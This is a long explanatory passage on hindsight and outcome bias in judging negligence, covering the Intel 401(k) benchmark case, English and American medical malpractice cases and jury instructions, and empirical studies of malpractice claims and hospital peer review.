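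The US Supreme Court is considering what poor returns can prove. In *Anderson v. Intel*, two former employees accuse the managers of Intel's retirement plan of imprudently investing in hedge funds and private equity, as PLANADVISER's *Supreme Court to Review Intel 401(k) Case* explains. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in May 2025. The dispute is whether workers who rely on poor performance must identify a "meaningful benchmark" in their initial complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) describes such a benchmark as a suitable investment for comparison, which lets a court decide whether the claim is plausible enough to proceed.

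The Supreme Court heard the case on 6 October 2026. According to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*, the Court appeared likely to rule for Intel, and several justices favoured requiring a meaningful comparison in claims based on underperformance. The Court had not announced a decision by early December.

Intel's supporters say that without such a rule, workers could sue whenever some other investment had done better. ERIC, a group representing employers, objects to "cherry-picking" those investments after the fact. Intel itself argues that funds have different aims and that some are designed to protect savings from volatility, as PLANADVISER's *Intel Urges SCOTUS to Use Apples to Apples Benchmark in ERISA Case* reports. The US Department of Labor also supports Intel.

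The workers reply that judges invented the rule and that it is a "poor proxy" for prudence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel Workers Savage 401(k) Benchmark Rule in High Court Brief* (2026). AARP, which represents older Americans, supports them. It argues that workers should not have to find a "near-identical" fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AARP Criticizes Rigid Take on 401(k) Benchmarks in SCOTUS Brief* (2026).

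The likelihood ratio supports Intel on the need for some comparison. When share prices are rising, a fund designed to limit losses will trail the stock market whether or not its managers are prudent, so the shortfall has a likelihood ratio close to one. Comparing the fund with one that has similar aims and risks removes most of the effect of the rising market.

Even with a good benchmark, one bad year is weak evidence of imprudence. If imprudent managers trail the benchmark in 60% of years and prudent ones in 50%, one bad year raises a 10% probability of imprudence to just under 12%. Ten bad years in a row would raise it to about 41%, if the years were independent. A longer record is better evidence, just as a surgeon's death rate over hundreds of operations is better evidence than one death.

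The workers' strongest argument is that they lack information. A court may decide whether to dismiss their claim at the outset, before they have had a chance to obtain the managers' internal documents. They are much like Byrne, who could not see into the warehouse, and they need only a plausible claim to go further. Bramwell's reason for helping Byrne applies to them too. Pollock's reason does not, because barrels rarely fall from carefully run warehouses, while carefully run funds often trail others.

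So it makes sense to require a fair comparison when poor returns are the only evidence, but requiring a near-identical fund would go too far. October Three's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Intel Hedge Fund Litigation* reports the workers' objection that the rule leaves no remedy when managers' conduct is so extreme that no close comparator exists. A concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit partly answers this objection because, as the law firm Baker Botts summarises it, workers need no comparator if they directly allege a flawed decision-making process. This helps only workers who already know how the managers made their decisions.

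## Medical negligence: the 1947 spinal anaesthetics

On 13 October 1947, Albert Woolley and Cecil Roe had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, one for damaged knee cartilage and the other for a hydrocele, a collection of fluid around a testicle. Both received an anaesthetic injected into the spine and became permanently paralysed from the waist down.

Like Byrne, the two men could prove their injuries but not what had caused them. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, Lord Justice Denning said that the injuries called for an explanation from the hospital and the anaesthetist, Dr Graham. The defendants gave one with the help of leading specialists. In Denning's view, *res ipsa loquitur* then no longer applied, and the court only had to decide from the facts it now knew whether anyone had been negligent.

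The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules that were not sterile on the outside. A needle that touched the outside could carry germs into the patient's spine, and this had caused infections. To prevent them, the hospital's senior anaesthetist, Dr Pooler, began keeping the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant also called carbolic acid. Graham adopted the method. He knew phenol would be extremely dangerous if it reached the spine, so he checked every ampoule for cracks before using it.

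The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see or feel. Enough anaesthetic remained to numb the patients, so the injections seemed to work normally. Professor Macintosh's 1951 textbook first drew British anaesthetists' attention to such cracks, and the judge found that a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known of the risk.

Some hospitals already dyed their disinfectant a deep colour, which would probably have revealed the leak. Lord Justice Somervell said this precaution required only "the speaking of a sentence" to a nurse. In Judge Hand's formula, the burden was close to zero and the loss was enormous, so even a tiny known probability of an invisible crack would have made it negligent to leave out the dye. The defence succeeded because, given what anaesthetists knew in 1947, an ampoule that passed inspection seemed to carry no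 such risk. Somervell also inferred that Graham had probably never thought of the dye, because he had nothing to gain by leaving it out, whereas a driver who is late has a motive for taking a risk.

"We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Denning said. He judged the hospital's nurses by the same standard. He thought that someone must have handled the ampoules carelessly, because they were quite strong, but that the only foreseeable consequence was wasted anaesthetic. Anyone who knocked an ampoule would look for a crack and, finding none, assume it was safe. All three judges ruled against the patients.

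Denning thought that doctors should learn from the accident, which had revealed the danger. He said that a hospital that kept storing ampoules this way after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. The paralysis of two men therefore changed the standard of care for later anaesthetists, though it could not be held against Graham.

### Did the court have the right cause?

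Macintosh proposed the phenol explanation, and leading neurologists disagreed with it at the time. In an interview 30 years after the verdict, Graham said he believed the needles or syringes had become contaminated during sterilisation. According to a later account that supports his view, nobody had replaced the descaling liquid in the sterilising pan with water on the day of the operations.

Denning called the case "a most extraordinary chapter of accidents". On the court's theory, two ampoules had invisible cracks, both were used in successive operations on the same day, and none of the others was damaged. No experiment had reproduced a crack of that kind. The coincidence favours the later theory of a contaminated pan, because two injuries on one day are much more likely if a single mistake caused both than if two rare cracks happened independently.

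If that theory is correct, the court took care to avoid hindsight about a danger that did not harm the patients. Hospital staff could have recognised in 1947 that leaving descaling liquid in a pan used for surgical instruments was a mistake, and the patients might well have won. A judgment based on foresight excludes later knowledge of the risk, but it still depends on an accurate account of what people did, which investigators can usually establish only after something has gone wrong.

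### Who decides what is reasonable

The judges in Roe measured Graham against other competent anaesthetists. Three years later, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) set a general test of this kind in English law. In August 1954, John Bolam's doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant and without holding him down, and he fractured his hips. Relaxants made fractures less likely but carried a small risk of death, and doctors disagreed about whether to use them routinely.

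Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. He also borrowed Denning's image, warning jurors not to look at 1954 through "1957 spectacles", and they found for the hospital.

Like the other pre-existing standards that Rachlinski described, the Bolam test offers some protection against hindsight. It also lets the profession set its own standard, so doctors who followed a careless practice could avoid liability if enough respectable colleagues did the same.

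The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited this power in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital in 1984 when he twice had serious difficulty breathing. Nurses called a senior doctor both times, but she did not come. He later stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have seen him. It argued that the doctor would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and that leaving him without one would have been acceptable care. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether it would have been.

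The Lords held that a court can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. Where a decision involves weighing risks against benefits, the judge must be satisfied that the experts have weighed them. The Lords expected courts to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and they did not do so in Patrick's case. Inserting the tube had its own risks, and he had seemed well between the episodes, so the Lords accepted the defence experts' view as reasonable and his family lost.

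American courts also traditionally relied on professional custom. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes a typical rule based on the "customary and proper methods" of the doctor's branch of medicine. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of the law of medical malpractice. Its restatements influence courts but do not bind them.

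The new standard is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a note in a law school casebook, customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it. epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for doctors, explains that juries may override custom. A doctor who followed the usual practice could therefore still lose if the evidence showed that it was not competent.

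In some states this is a modest change. Washington already tells jurors that what doctors usually do is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, and Pennsylvania's highest court refused in 1971 to let the profession set its own standard through a harmful custom. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) welcome the restatement as a chance to focus more directly on patient safety. They expect states to adopt it at different times and to different degrees, and they advise doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

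The restatement may make verdicts more vulnerable to hindsight. Jurors who know that a patient had cancer can still accept evidence that most doctors would not have ordered a scan, but they may find it harder to accept that a competent doctor would not have ordered one. The wording limits this danger, though, because it refers to what other medical providers regard as competent, not to the jurors' own view.

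### What juries are told about bad results

Some American judges go beyond the usual warning that a bad result does not prove negligence, and tell jurors that a doctor is not liable for a mere "error of judgment". States disagree about whether judges should give this instruction.

In *Pringle v. Rapaport* (2009), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania considered the case of Austin Pringle, whose shoulder became stuck behind his mother's pubic bone during birth. Dr Rapaport tried three manoeuvres, and the third succeeded. The delivery tore nerves in Austin's neck and paralysed his right arm. Experts for both sides agreed that Rapaport had used the right procedures in the right order, so the case depended on how hard he had pulled.

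The family's expert said that an injury this severe does not happen unless the doctor negligently uses too much force. The defence expert agreed that the force was excessive, but only in the sense that it was more than this baby's nerves could tolerate. He found no evidence that Rapaport had pulled harder than doctors usually do in normal deliveries. By his account, only the injury showed that the force was excessive, and a doctor using normal force could not have known this in advance.

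The trial judge told jurors that a doctor who uses reasonable care is not liable for a "mere error in judgment", and they found for Rapaport. The Superior Court ordered a new trial and banned the instruction from malpractice cases in the state. The court reasoned that the instruction implies negligence is excused when it takes the form of a bad judgment. It also said the instruction draws attention to what the doctor was thinking, when liability depends only on whether the doctor's conduct met the standard of care.

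The court found another contradiction in the judge's instructions. He had given jurors the *res ipsa loquitur* instruction, which allowed them to infer negligence from the injury itself, and then told them not to presume negligence from "an unfortunate result". The two instructions can be reconciled, since jurors may infer negligence from a particular injury without presuming that negligence causes every bad result. But nobody explained this to the jury, and the court was right to think that the instructions would confuse people who heard them only in a judge's closing remarks.

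The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the ban in *Passarello v. Grumbine* (2014). The case concerned Anthony Passarello, a two-month-old boy who died of a viral infection of the heart after his paediatrician attributed his symptoms to acid reflux and reactions to vaccines. The paediatrician's lawyer had asked the jury whether a careless doctor would spend 15 to 20 minutes on the phone with worried parents on a Sunday. The appeal courts thought this argument, combined with the instruction, invited jurors to judge how conscientious she was instead of whether she should have ordered more tests.

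The trial judge had also told the jury not to "rely on hindsight" or treat a disastrous result as proof of negligence. The Supreme Court did not dispute that principle. In a suitable case, a defendant can still ask the judge to tell jurors that a bad result does not by itself establish negligence, as long as the judge avoids the phrase "error in judgment".

### Why Washington kept its instruction

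Washington has repeatedly revised its jury instruction on doctors' errors of judgment. In 1912, a judge could tell jurors that doctors were not liable for an "honest mistake". In 1959, the state's Supreme Court rejected a passage that required only good faith, and in 1986 it removed the word "honest", which implied that a patient had to prove dishonesty. In 2002, the committee that drafts model instructions replaced "error of judgment" with "exercise of judgment". Under the current version, a doctor is not liable for selecting one of two or more treatments or diagnoses if the doctor used reasonable care and skill in making that choice.

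The Washington Supreme Court approved this version by five votes to four in *Fergen v. Sestero* (2015). Paul Fergen had seen Dr Sestero about a small, soft lump on his ankle. Sestero thought it was a harmless cyst, ordered an X-ray and referred him to a specialist. The radiologist noted that an ultrasound might help, but Sestero did not order one. About 13 months later Fergen had a seizure, and doctors found that the lump had been a rare and aggressive cancer. He died after long treatment. The court decided his family's case together with that of Anil Appukuttan, who visited an emergency department five times in four days with a worsening leg injury. None of the doctors measured the pressure in his leg, and he suffered permanent damage.

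The majority thought the instruction useful because it reminds jurors that medicine is inexact and that careful doctors can disagree. They also thought it did not lower the standard, because it expressly requires reasonable care. They did not require proof that a doctor had consciously considered and rejected the correct diagnosis. Sestero was not sure that he had thought of cancer as a real possibility, but the majority held that his choices about tests and referrals were enough to justify the instruction.

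Justice Stephens, in dissent, argued that the instruction described the wrong dispute. The patients claimed that their doctors had not taken enough steps before choosing a diagnosis, not that they had chosen badly between two. An instruction about choosing between diagnoses directs attention away from the missing ultrasound or pressure test, with the judge's authority behind it. She also pointed out that medicine always involves judgment, so the majority's low threshold would allow the instruction in almost any case.

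Appukuttan's lawyers said that giving the instruction was "tantamount" to ordering a verdict for the doctor, because doctors had won the reported cases in which judges gave it. This is weak evidence, because a patient who wins has no reason to appeal against the instruction, so most reported cases would be defence victories even if the instruction had no effect on jurors. In the 1912 case, the patient won despite the instruction. Stephens conceded that there was no scientific study of its effect on juries, though she thought the risk of confusion was reason enough to drop it.

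Much of the trouble comes from the word "error", which can mean a choice that turned out badly or one that was unreasonable when the doctor made it. The Washington majority used the first meaning when it said that Sestero "just chose wrong". Oregon's Supreme Court, which the Pennsylvania court quotes, used the second when it said that a doctor who meets the standard of care has by definition made no error of judgment. A juror who hears that doctors are not liable for errors has to guess which meaning the judge intends.

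Washington's current wording avoids that ambiguity, but it still has the judge give the defence's account of the case. Pennsylvania's approach is better, since a judge can explain that a bad result does not prove negligence without mentioning judgment. Neither approach is likely to reduce hindsight bias much, because the judge in the drawbridge experiment gave a longer warning and it made almost no difference.

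In March 2026, the Washington Supreme Court again upheld the use of the instruction in *Beard v. The Everett Clinic, PLLC*. Supak Beard, who had lupus, a chronic autoimmune disease, went to her specialist, Dr Gala, with a fever and joint pain. Gala treated her for a lupus flare-up and ordered tests for infection. Three weeks later, Beard died after her small intestine perforated, and a pathology report showed she had tuberculosis in her digestive tract. The court said there must be evidence that both the doctor's process and the choice itself met the standard of care. This evidence can come from medical records and the doctor's actions, and need not include an account of the doctor's private thoughts. Stephens, by then chief justice, agreed with the result but still wanted to abolish the instruction, a question the court had declined to consider.

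The defence in Beard's case used a more promising safeguard. Its expert, Dr Volkmann, first received only the information that Gala had up to 1 March, the day of the appointment. She concluded that Gala had met the standard of care, and she did not change her opinion after learning what happened. This procedure is close to what Oeberst and Goeckenjan proposed for German courts. The family's expert, by contrast, knew the outcome when he formed his opinion. The safeguard is incomplete because an expert hired for a malpractice case can guess that something went wrong and knows which side is paying. Volkmann also had a reason to stand by an opinion she had already given. But her first assessment could not draw on the tuberculosis diagnosis.

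### Do payments follow the care or the injury?

Researchers have tested whether compensation depends on substandard care by asking doctors to review the care and comparing their opinions with the legal outcome.

The most discouraging results are in *Relation between Negligent Adverse Events and the Outcomes of Medical-Malpractice Litigation* (Brennan, Sox and Burstin, 1996), which followed 51 lawsuits by patients whose hospital records doctors had already reviewed for a large study of New York hospitals. By the end of 1995, 46 had closed. Patients received money in five of the nine cases where the reviewers had found an injury caused by negligence, six of the 13 where they had found an injury but no negligence, and 10 of the 24 where they had found no injury from treatment.

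Disability predicted payment much better than negligence did. Seven of the eight patients with a permanent disability received money, at an average of $201,250. In a statistical analysis of several factors, including negligence, permanent disability was the only significant predictor of payment.

Nine negligent injuries, however, are too few to show that negligence has no effect. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello, Gawande and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Patients received money for 653 of the 889 injuries that reviewers attributed to medical error (73%) and for 145 of the 515 that they did not (28%). The average payment was $521,560 when there had been an error and $313,205 when there had not. Another 37 claims involved no verifiable injury, and six led to payment.

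About 81% of the paid claims therefore involved an error. The system failed to pay 236 patients injured by error, more than the 151 patients it paid when no error had occurred.

These figures may make the system look better than it is. The reviewers could see how each claim had ended. The researchers told them to ignore this, but knowing that an insurer had paid may have made an error easier to find. The reviewers also looked for medical error rather than negligence, and a reasonably careful doctor can make a mistake. The New York reviewers worked from hospital records before the lawsuits ended, so the payments could not have influenced them. But Studdert's reviewers also had better information, because claim files contain expert opinions and sworn testimony that hospital records lack.

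An earlier study of malpractice claims, *The Influence of Standard of Care and Severity of Injury* (Taragin and colleagues, 1992), separates the quality of care from the severity of the injury more clearly. It examined 8,231 closed cases from New Jersey. Patients received payment in 91% of the cases where the insurer's reviewers thought the care indefensible and 21% of those where they thought it defensible. Severity mattered much less, with payment in 39% of cases involving the least severe injuries and 47% of those involving the most severe. Among cases that juries decided, severity had no clear relation to whether the patient won.

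The 91% figure partly reflects the insurer's use of these reviews to decide which cases to settle. Jury verdicts are a more independent test. In *Doctors & Juries* (2007), Peters reviewed three decades of research that compared verdicts with doctors' opinions of the care. Jurors responded to the quality of care, but patients with strong evidence of negligence still won only about half of their trials. Patients won 20% to 30% of trials when the evidence was borderline and about 10% to 20% when it was weak.

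Jurors do not necessarily ignore half of all clear negligence, since two things could make them look more lenient than they are. Insurers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the strong cases that reach a jury probably have some weakness that the reviewers missed or discounted. Alternatively, reviewers who know about an injury may be too quick to call the care negligent, a problem that also affects hospitals' own reviews. Neither explanation gives much support to the common complaint that juries punish careful doctors for bad results, since patients with weak cases nearly always lose.

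Newer figures describe the malpractice system but don't measure the quality of care. Jena, Chandra and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of Medical Malpractice Litigation against US Physicians*, found that doctors won about 80% of the few cases that reached a verdict. Schaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims among US Physicians by Specialty*, found that paid claims fell from 20.1 per 1,000 doctors a year in 1992–1996 to 8.9 in 2009–2014. Over the same period, the average payment rose by 23% after inflation, to about $353,000. Paid claims may have fallen because care became safer, or because injured patients found it harder to bring a claim.

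Severity should affect how much a patient who wins receives, because compensation is meant to cover the loss, and a lifetime of nursing costs more than a month off work. The law fails only if severity also determines who gets paid. This can happen even when jurors are unbiased. An insurer that could lose several million dollars at trial may settle even a defensible claim. A patient with a strong claim worth $20,000 may not find a lawyer, because most American malpractice lawyers take a share of the winnings and a trial with medical experts can cost more than the claim is worth.

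## Hospital peer review: the same care with a different outcome

Most injured patients never sue, but the doctor's colleagues may still evaluate the care through medical peer review, usually from the patient's record. Edbril and Lagasse (1999), in *Relationship between Malpractice Litigation and Human Errors*, compared peer review with legal action at an American university hospital between 1992 and 1994. Out of 37,924 anaesthetics, the anaesthesiology department reviewed 734 cases with a bad outcome. Only 18 cases led to legal action, and 13 of those had gone no further than a lawyer's letter by the end of 1997.

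### How a review works

At this hospital, a review began when a staff member reported a bad outcome or one of its trained chart reviewers noticed one. Two anaesthesiologists read the record or contacted the colleague involved to confirm what had happened, then wrote a summary. The department, which had about 25 staff anaesthesiologists and 36 trainees, met monthly to discuss the cases and agree on a verdict.

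The department had to decide whether the cause was human error or system error. It recognised five kinds of human error: poor technique, misuse of equipment, ignoring available data, failing to seek data, and inadequate knowledge. Any of these counted as a departure from the standard of care. System errors included equipment that failed despite proper checks and accidents that followed a properly performed technique. The department also rated the severity of each injury from 1 (no change in the patient's hospital course) to 5 (death).

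The department's peer review found human error by anaesthesia staff in 90 of the 734 cases, and 13 of those errors caused a disabling injury. None of the 13 led to legal action, and the department found no human error in the 18 cases that did. Edbril and Lagasse think the legal system is more likely to be at fault than the reviewers, but their numbers are too small to show this. The department counted 229 disabling injuries, so lawyers who picked 18 of them at random would have missed all 13 about a third of the time. The department was also judging its own members, and it attributed all 18 legal cases to the limits of current diagnosis or treatment, a category that could easily hide a colleague's mistake.

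A review that starts from a bad outcome also misses careless treatment that ended well. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, it would miss 95 of the 100 careless ones. Some hospitals review a wider range of cases. Stanford Health Care's *Peer Review and Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2025), for example, covers potential as well as actual harm, including harm from failing to follow procedures designed to reduce human error.

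Hospitals also differ in who reviews cases. At Holy Cross Germantown Hospital, a departmental committee can review a case as a group or leave it to a single reviewer. In Ohio, University Hospitals' *UH East Market UMS Peer Review Policy* provides a form for rating each case and a separate procedure for requesting outside reviewers.

If reviewers find serious problems, the hospital can restrict or withdraw the doctor's clinical privileges (permission to treat patients there). The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* describes a procedure that counts as fair to the doctor. The hospital gives the doctor its reasons and at least 30 days to request a hearing. The doctor may bring a lawyer, cross-examine witnesses and submit a written statement, and nobody in direct economic competition with the doctor may decide the case. If waiting could put someone in imminent danger, the hospital can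 suspend the doctor before holding the hearing.

Hospitals must report restrictions that last more than 30 days to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database that hospitals consult when they appoint doctors. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* says hospitals must report a doctor who for more than 30 days cannot operate without a supervisor present, but not one whose supervisor only reads the records afterwards. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation, even if the doctor did not know about the investigation. A formal inquiry into concerns about one doctor counts as an investigation, but routine review of all doctors does not.

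### Immunity and secrecy

Reviewers may compete for patients with the doctor they are judging. A doctor who loses privileges can accuse them of trying to remove a rival, and American antitrust law allows triple damages. Congress wanted more peer review to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state where nobody knew their record, and it thought the threat of these damages unreasonably discouraged doctors from taking part. The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* therefore protects reviewers and hospitals from damages.

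To qualify for the protection, a hospital must reasonably believe that its action furthers the quality of care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor a fair procedure, and reasonably believe that the facts it then knows justify the action. Courts presume that the hospital met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act thus applies a foresight standard to reviewers as well. A hospital that suspends a doctor who later turns out to be blameless keeps its immunity if the decision was reasonable on the facts it had.

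The immunity does not cover civil rights claims or people who knowingly give false information, and patients can still sue for malpractice. A hospital that substantially fails to report restrictions to the data bank can lose its protection for three years.

These provisions protect reviewers from damages but do not make their discussions confidential. Confidentiality comes mainly from state law and hospital policy. UCSD Health's *Medical Staff Peer Review* (2025) forbids copying peer review documents without authorisation. After reaching a decision, Beacon Health System's committee must destroy its working notes, including the reviewers' questions and any written replies from the doctor.

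The main argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read the file has good reason to write as little as possible, and a colleague who has made a mistake has good reason not to admit it. The argument against it is that injured patients cannot learn what the hospital's own experts concluded, so they have to pay for their own. Secrecy also makes bias hard to detect. If a committee is harsher whenever a patient dies, nobody outside can discover this, and the hospital may not be able to either once the notes are gone. Keeping anonymised ratings for researchers would partly address this objection without exposing individual discussions.

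### One case, two endings

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether doctors judge a colleague more harshly when the patient's injury is worse. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into two sets, each containing one version of every case, and gave one set to each of 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

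When a temporary injury became permanent, the proportion of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When a permanent injury became temporary, it rose by 28 points. Ratings were significantly worse for the more severe injury in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Hugh and Dekker point out in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that a severe outcome also made reviewers more willing to give a judgment at all. The drop in approvals therefore meant more criticism rather than more ratings of "impossible to judge".

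Some of the shift may be sound inference. Permanent brain damage, for example, may suggest that a patient went without oxygen for longer than the record shows. But inference is unlikely to explain the whole shift, because the written account of the care was the same and the effect appeared in most of the cases. The patient was harmed in every version, so the experiment measures the effect of a worse injury, not the effect of knowing that an injury occurred.

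Other doctors have shown less bias. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002) reports on a study led by Arthur Hartz at the University of Iowa. In it, 219 family physicians read one-page summaries of malpractice cases and said whether they would have made the same decision as the defendant about referring the patient or ordering tests. When Hartz's team varied some of the cases, changing the outcome barely affected the answers, but changing the patient's symptoms affected them substantially. Most of the doctors defended a colleague whose patient had died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, while 80% criticised one who had missed appendicitis in a young woman who survived.

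The difference may come from the question each study asked. Caplan and colleagues asked doctors for an overall judgment of another doctor's care, while Hartz asked about one specific action, which let the doctors compare the case with their own practice.

In another experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read about a suicidal man whom a doctor had sent home from an emergency room and a potentially violent man whom a doctor had released from hospital. About half of them learned that the first patient killed himself two days later and the second killed someone after five days. This group rated the risk at release higher than the other psychiatrists did, but they were not significantly more likely to say that the care fell below the standard.

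This is only mildly reassuring. Among psychiatrists who did not belong to a forensic association, those who knew the outcome tended to find negligence more often, but the study would have needed almost three times as many such psychiatrists to confirm a difference of that size. A yes-or-no question about negligence can also miss changes of opinion that a seven-point risk scale detects. As in the drawbridge experiment, a higher estimate of the risk may change the verdict only in close cases.

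### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who all know that the patient died still disagree about the care. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed two sets of reviews in which trained doctors judged whether better care would have prevented a death. In the British set, 22 doctors reviewed the records of 191 patients over 65 admitted with respiratory complaints. In the American set, 13 doctors reviewed 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals.

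The reliability of a single review was about 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, which means that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the cases. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from unexplained inconsistency. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* found a lower reliability, 0.14, for a single review.

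How well reviewers agree depends on the question they are asked. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether treatment had harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists agreed more than chance would predict about the quality of care in 48 cases, although agreement can exceed chance and still be weak.

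Agreement between reviewers can also be misleading, because a shared bias makes them more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney, one of the researchers behind the 1991 experiment, about pairs of reviewers who read the same malpractice files. They agreed only slightly about temporary injuries and fairly well about permanent ones. The better agreement may just mean that both reviewers criticised the care whenever the injury was permanent.

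Disagreement among reviewers also inflates counts of preventable deaths. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer collected the American reviews for *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, their reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Manaseki-Holland, Hofer and colleagues later reanalysed these reviews alongside the British ones. After they corrected for reviewers' inconsistency, the proportion of deaths rated probably or definitely preventable fell below 1%.

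The correction works because an extreme rating usually depends partly on which reviewer read the record. In the British set, reviewers estimated on average that better care would have had a 17.5% chance of preventing the death. Suppose one reviewer puts a death at 60%, which is 42.5 points above that average. With a reliability of 0.27, a simple correction keeps only 27% of the gap, or about 11.5 points. The best guess of what a large panel would say is therefore about 29%, well below "more likely than not".

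Few deaths pass that line after correction, although the American sample deliberately included extra deaths with possible adverse events. But the correction estimates what a typical reviewer would think, and typical reviewers can be wrong. If one doctor spots a fatal mistake that the others miss, averaging makes the death look less preventable. According to a commentary published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that medicine was safer than people said. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against using such ratings to count preventable deaths. They propose that reviewers judge the quality of care without estimating whether the patient could have lived.

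### Hiding the outcome, and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewer, as the defence did at first with its expert in the Beard case. Caplan and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a large difference, though they did not test reviewers who were told no outcome. But reviewers can guess that something went wrong. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist who, whenever a lawyer sends him X-rays, immediately wonders what somebody missed. They say that the only way to recreate the original conditions exactly is to slip the X-ray unannounced into a stack of routine ones. A pathologist they cite recommends the same for microscope slides, using a mix of normal and abnormal ones. Hugh and Dekker call this approach "utopian" and say that Australian malpractice cases almost never use it.

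The outcome is easier to hide from reviewers for an X-ray than for a week in intensive care, where the later pages of the record describe what went wrong. Someone would have to remove those pages without removing information the doctor had at the time. Edbril and Lagasse also cite researchers who think reviewers need to know the outcome to agree with each other. Given Cheney's findings, it may be worth giving up some of that agreement.

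Some hospitals avoid the problem by reviewing decisions before there is an outcome. *Current practices in peer review in German radiation oncology*, a nationwide survey from 2025, describes peer review as a way to catch errors in a radiation plan before they can affect the patient. This works for treatment that doctors plan in advance, but not for emergencies, such as when a patient stops breathing and a doctor must act immediately.

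The evidence for written criteria is mixed. Edbril and Lagasse cite a study in which reviewers using their department's error categories agreed very well and were no more likely to find human error when the outcome was severe. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' reviewers had training and a form that guided them through the record, but they agreed poorly. The form listed what to examine, but the reviewers relied on their own judgment for the final verdict. Precise categories for the verdict may therefore matter more than a checklist for reading the record.

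Hindsight can also return if a reviewer chooses the criteria after learning the result. Hugh and Dekker describe a diabetic man who developed an infection after an operation on an ingrown toenail and eventually lost his lower leg. An expert for the patient said the surgeon should have given another antibiotic from the start, citing a handbook that says anaerobic bacteria are almost always involved in diabetic foot infections. Hugh and Dekker reply that this is true of later stages, that other bacteria usually start the infection, and that laboratory tests never found anaerobic bacteria in this patient's foot. One of them gave an expert opinion in the case, so they are not neutral. A hospital can limit this kind of dispute by choosing its criteria before it knows which patients came to harm.

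Using several reviewers reduces the effect of chance. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.25, two reviews reach 0.40 and four reach 0.57. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that a decision about a single death would need 12 reviews to reach 0.80. Few hospitals could get 12 reviews for every case, though it may be justified when a doctor's career is at stake. A survey like Hartz's is one way to get many opinions with little work, because each doctor reads only a page.

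Discussion is a poor substitute for independent reviews. Edbril and Lagasse cite research in which reviewers agreed much more after meeting to discuss a case, but Hofer and colleagues titled their 2000 study *Discussion between reviewers does not improve reliability of peer review of hospital quality*. Both findings can be true, because the members of one group may persuade each other while a second group settles on a different answer. Adding reviewers does not remove a bias they all share. If all 12 know that the patient died, their average rating will be more stable than a single reviewer's but just as affected by the death. Hiding the outcome and adding reviewers solve different problems, so a hospital should do both for its most serious cases if it can.

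Under RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan looks back at an earlier one and scores how far they agree with the colleague who interpreted it. The new scan gives the reviewer hindsight, because a tumour that is obvious now shows where to look on the old images. Many departments have since tried to change the purpose of peer review by moving to peer learning, in which radiologists share instructive cases, both good catches and misses, and discuss them without giving scores.

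Without a score to defend, a radiologist has less reason to hide a mistake, and the group can use the outcome freely to work out what to look for next time. Outcome bias also does less damage when nobody's record depends on the discussion. The evidence that peer review of any kind improves care is less settled. *Beyond Compliance*, a 2026 paper on how peer review works, distinguishes reviews that check compliance from reviews meant for improvement. It notes that some studies report measurable gains while others question the effect, and that few explain which features make peer review succeed.

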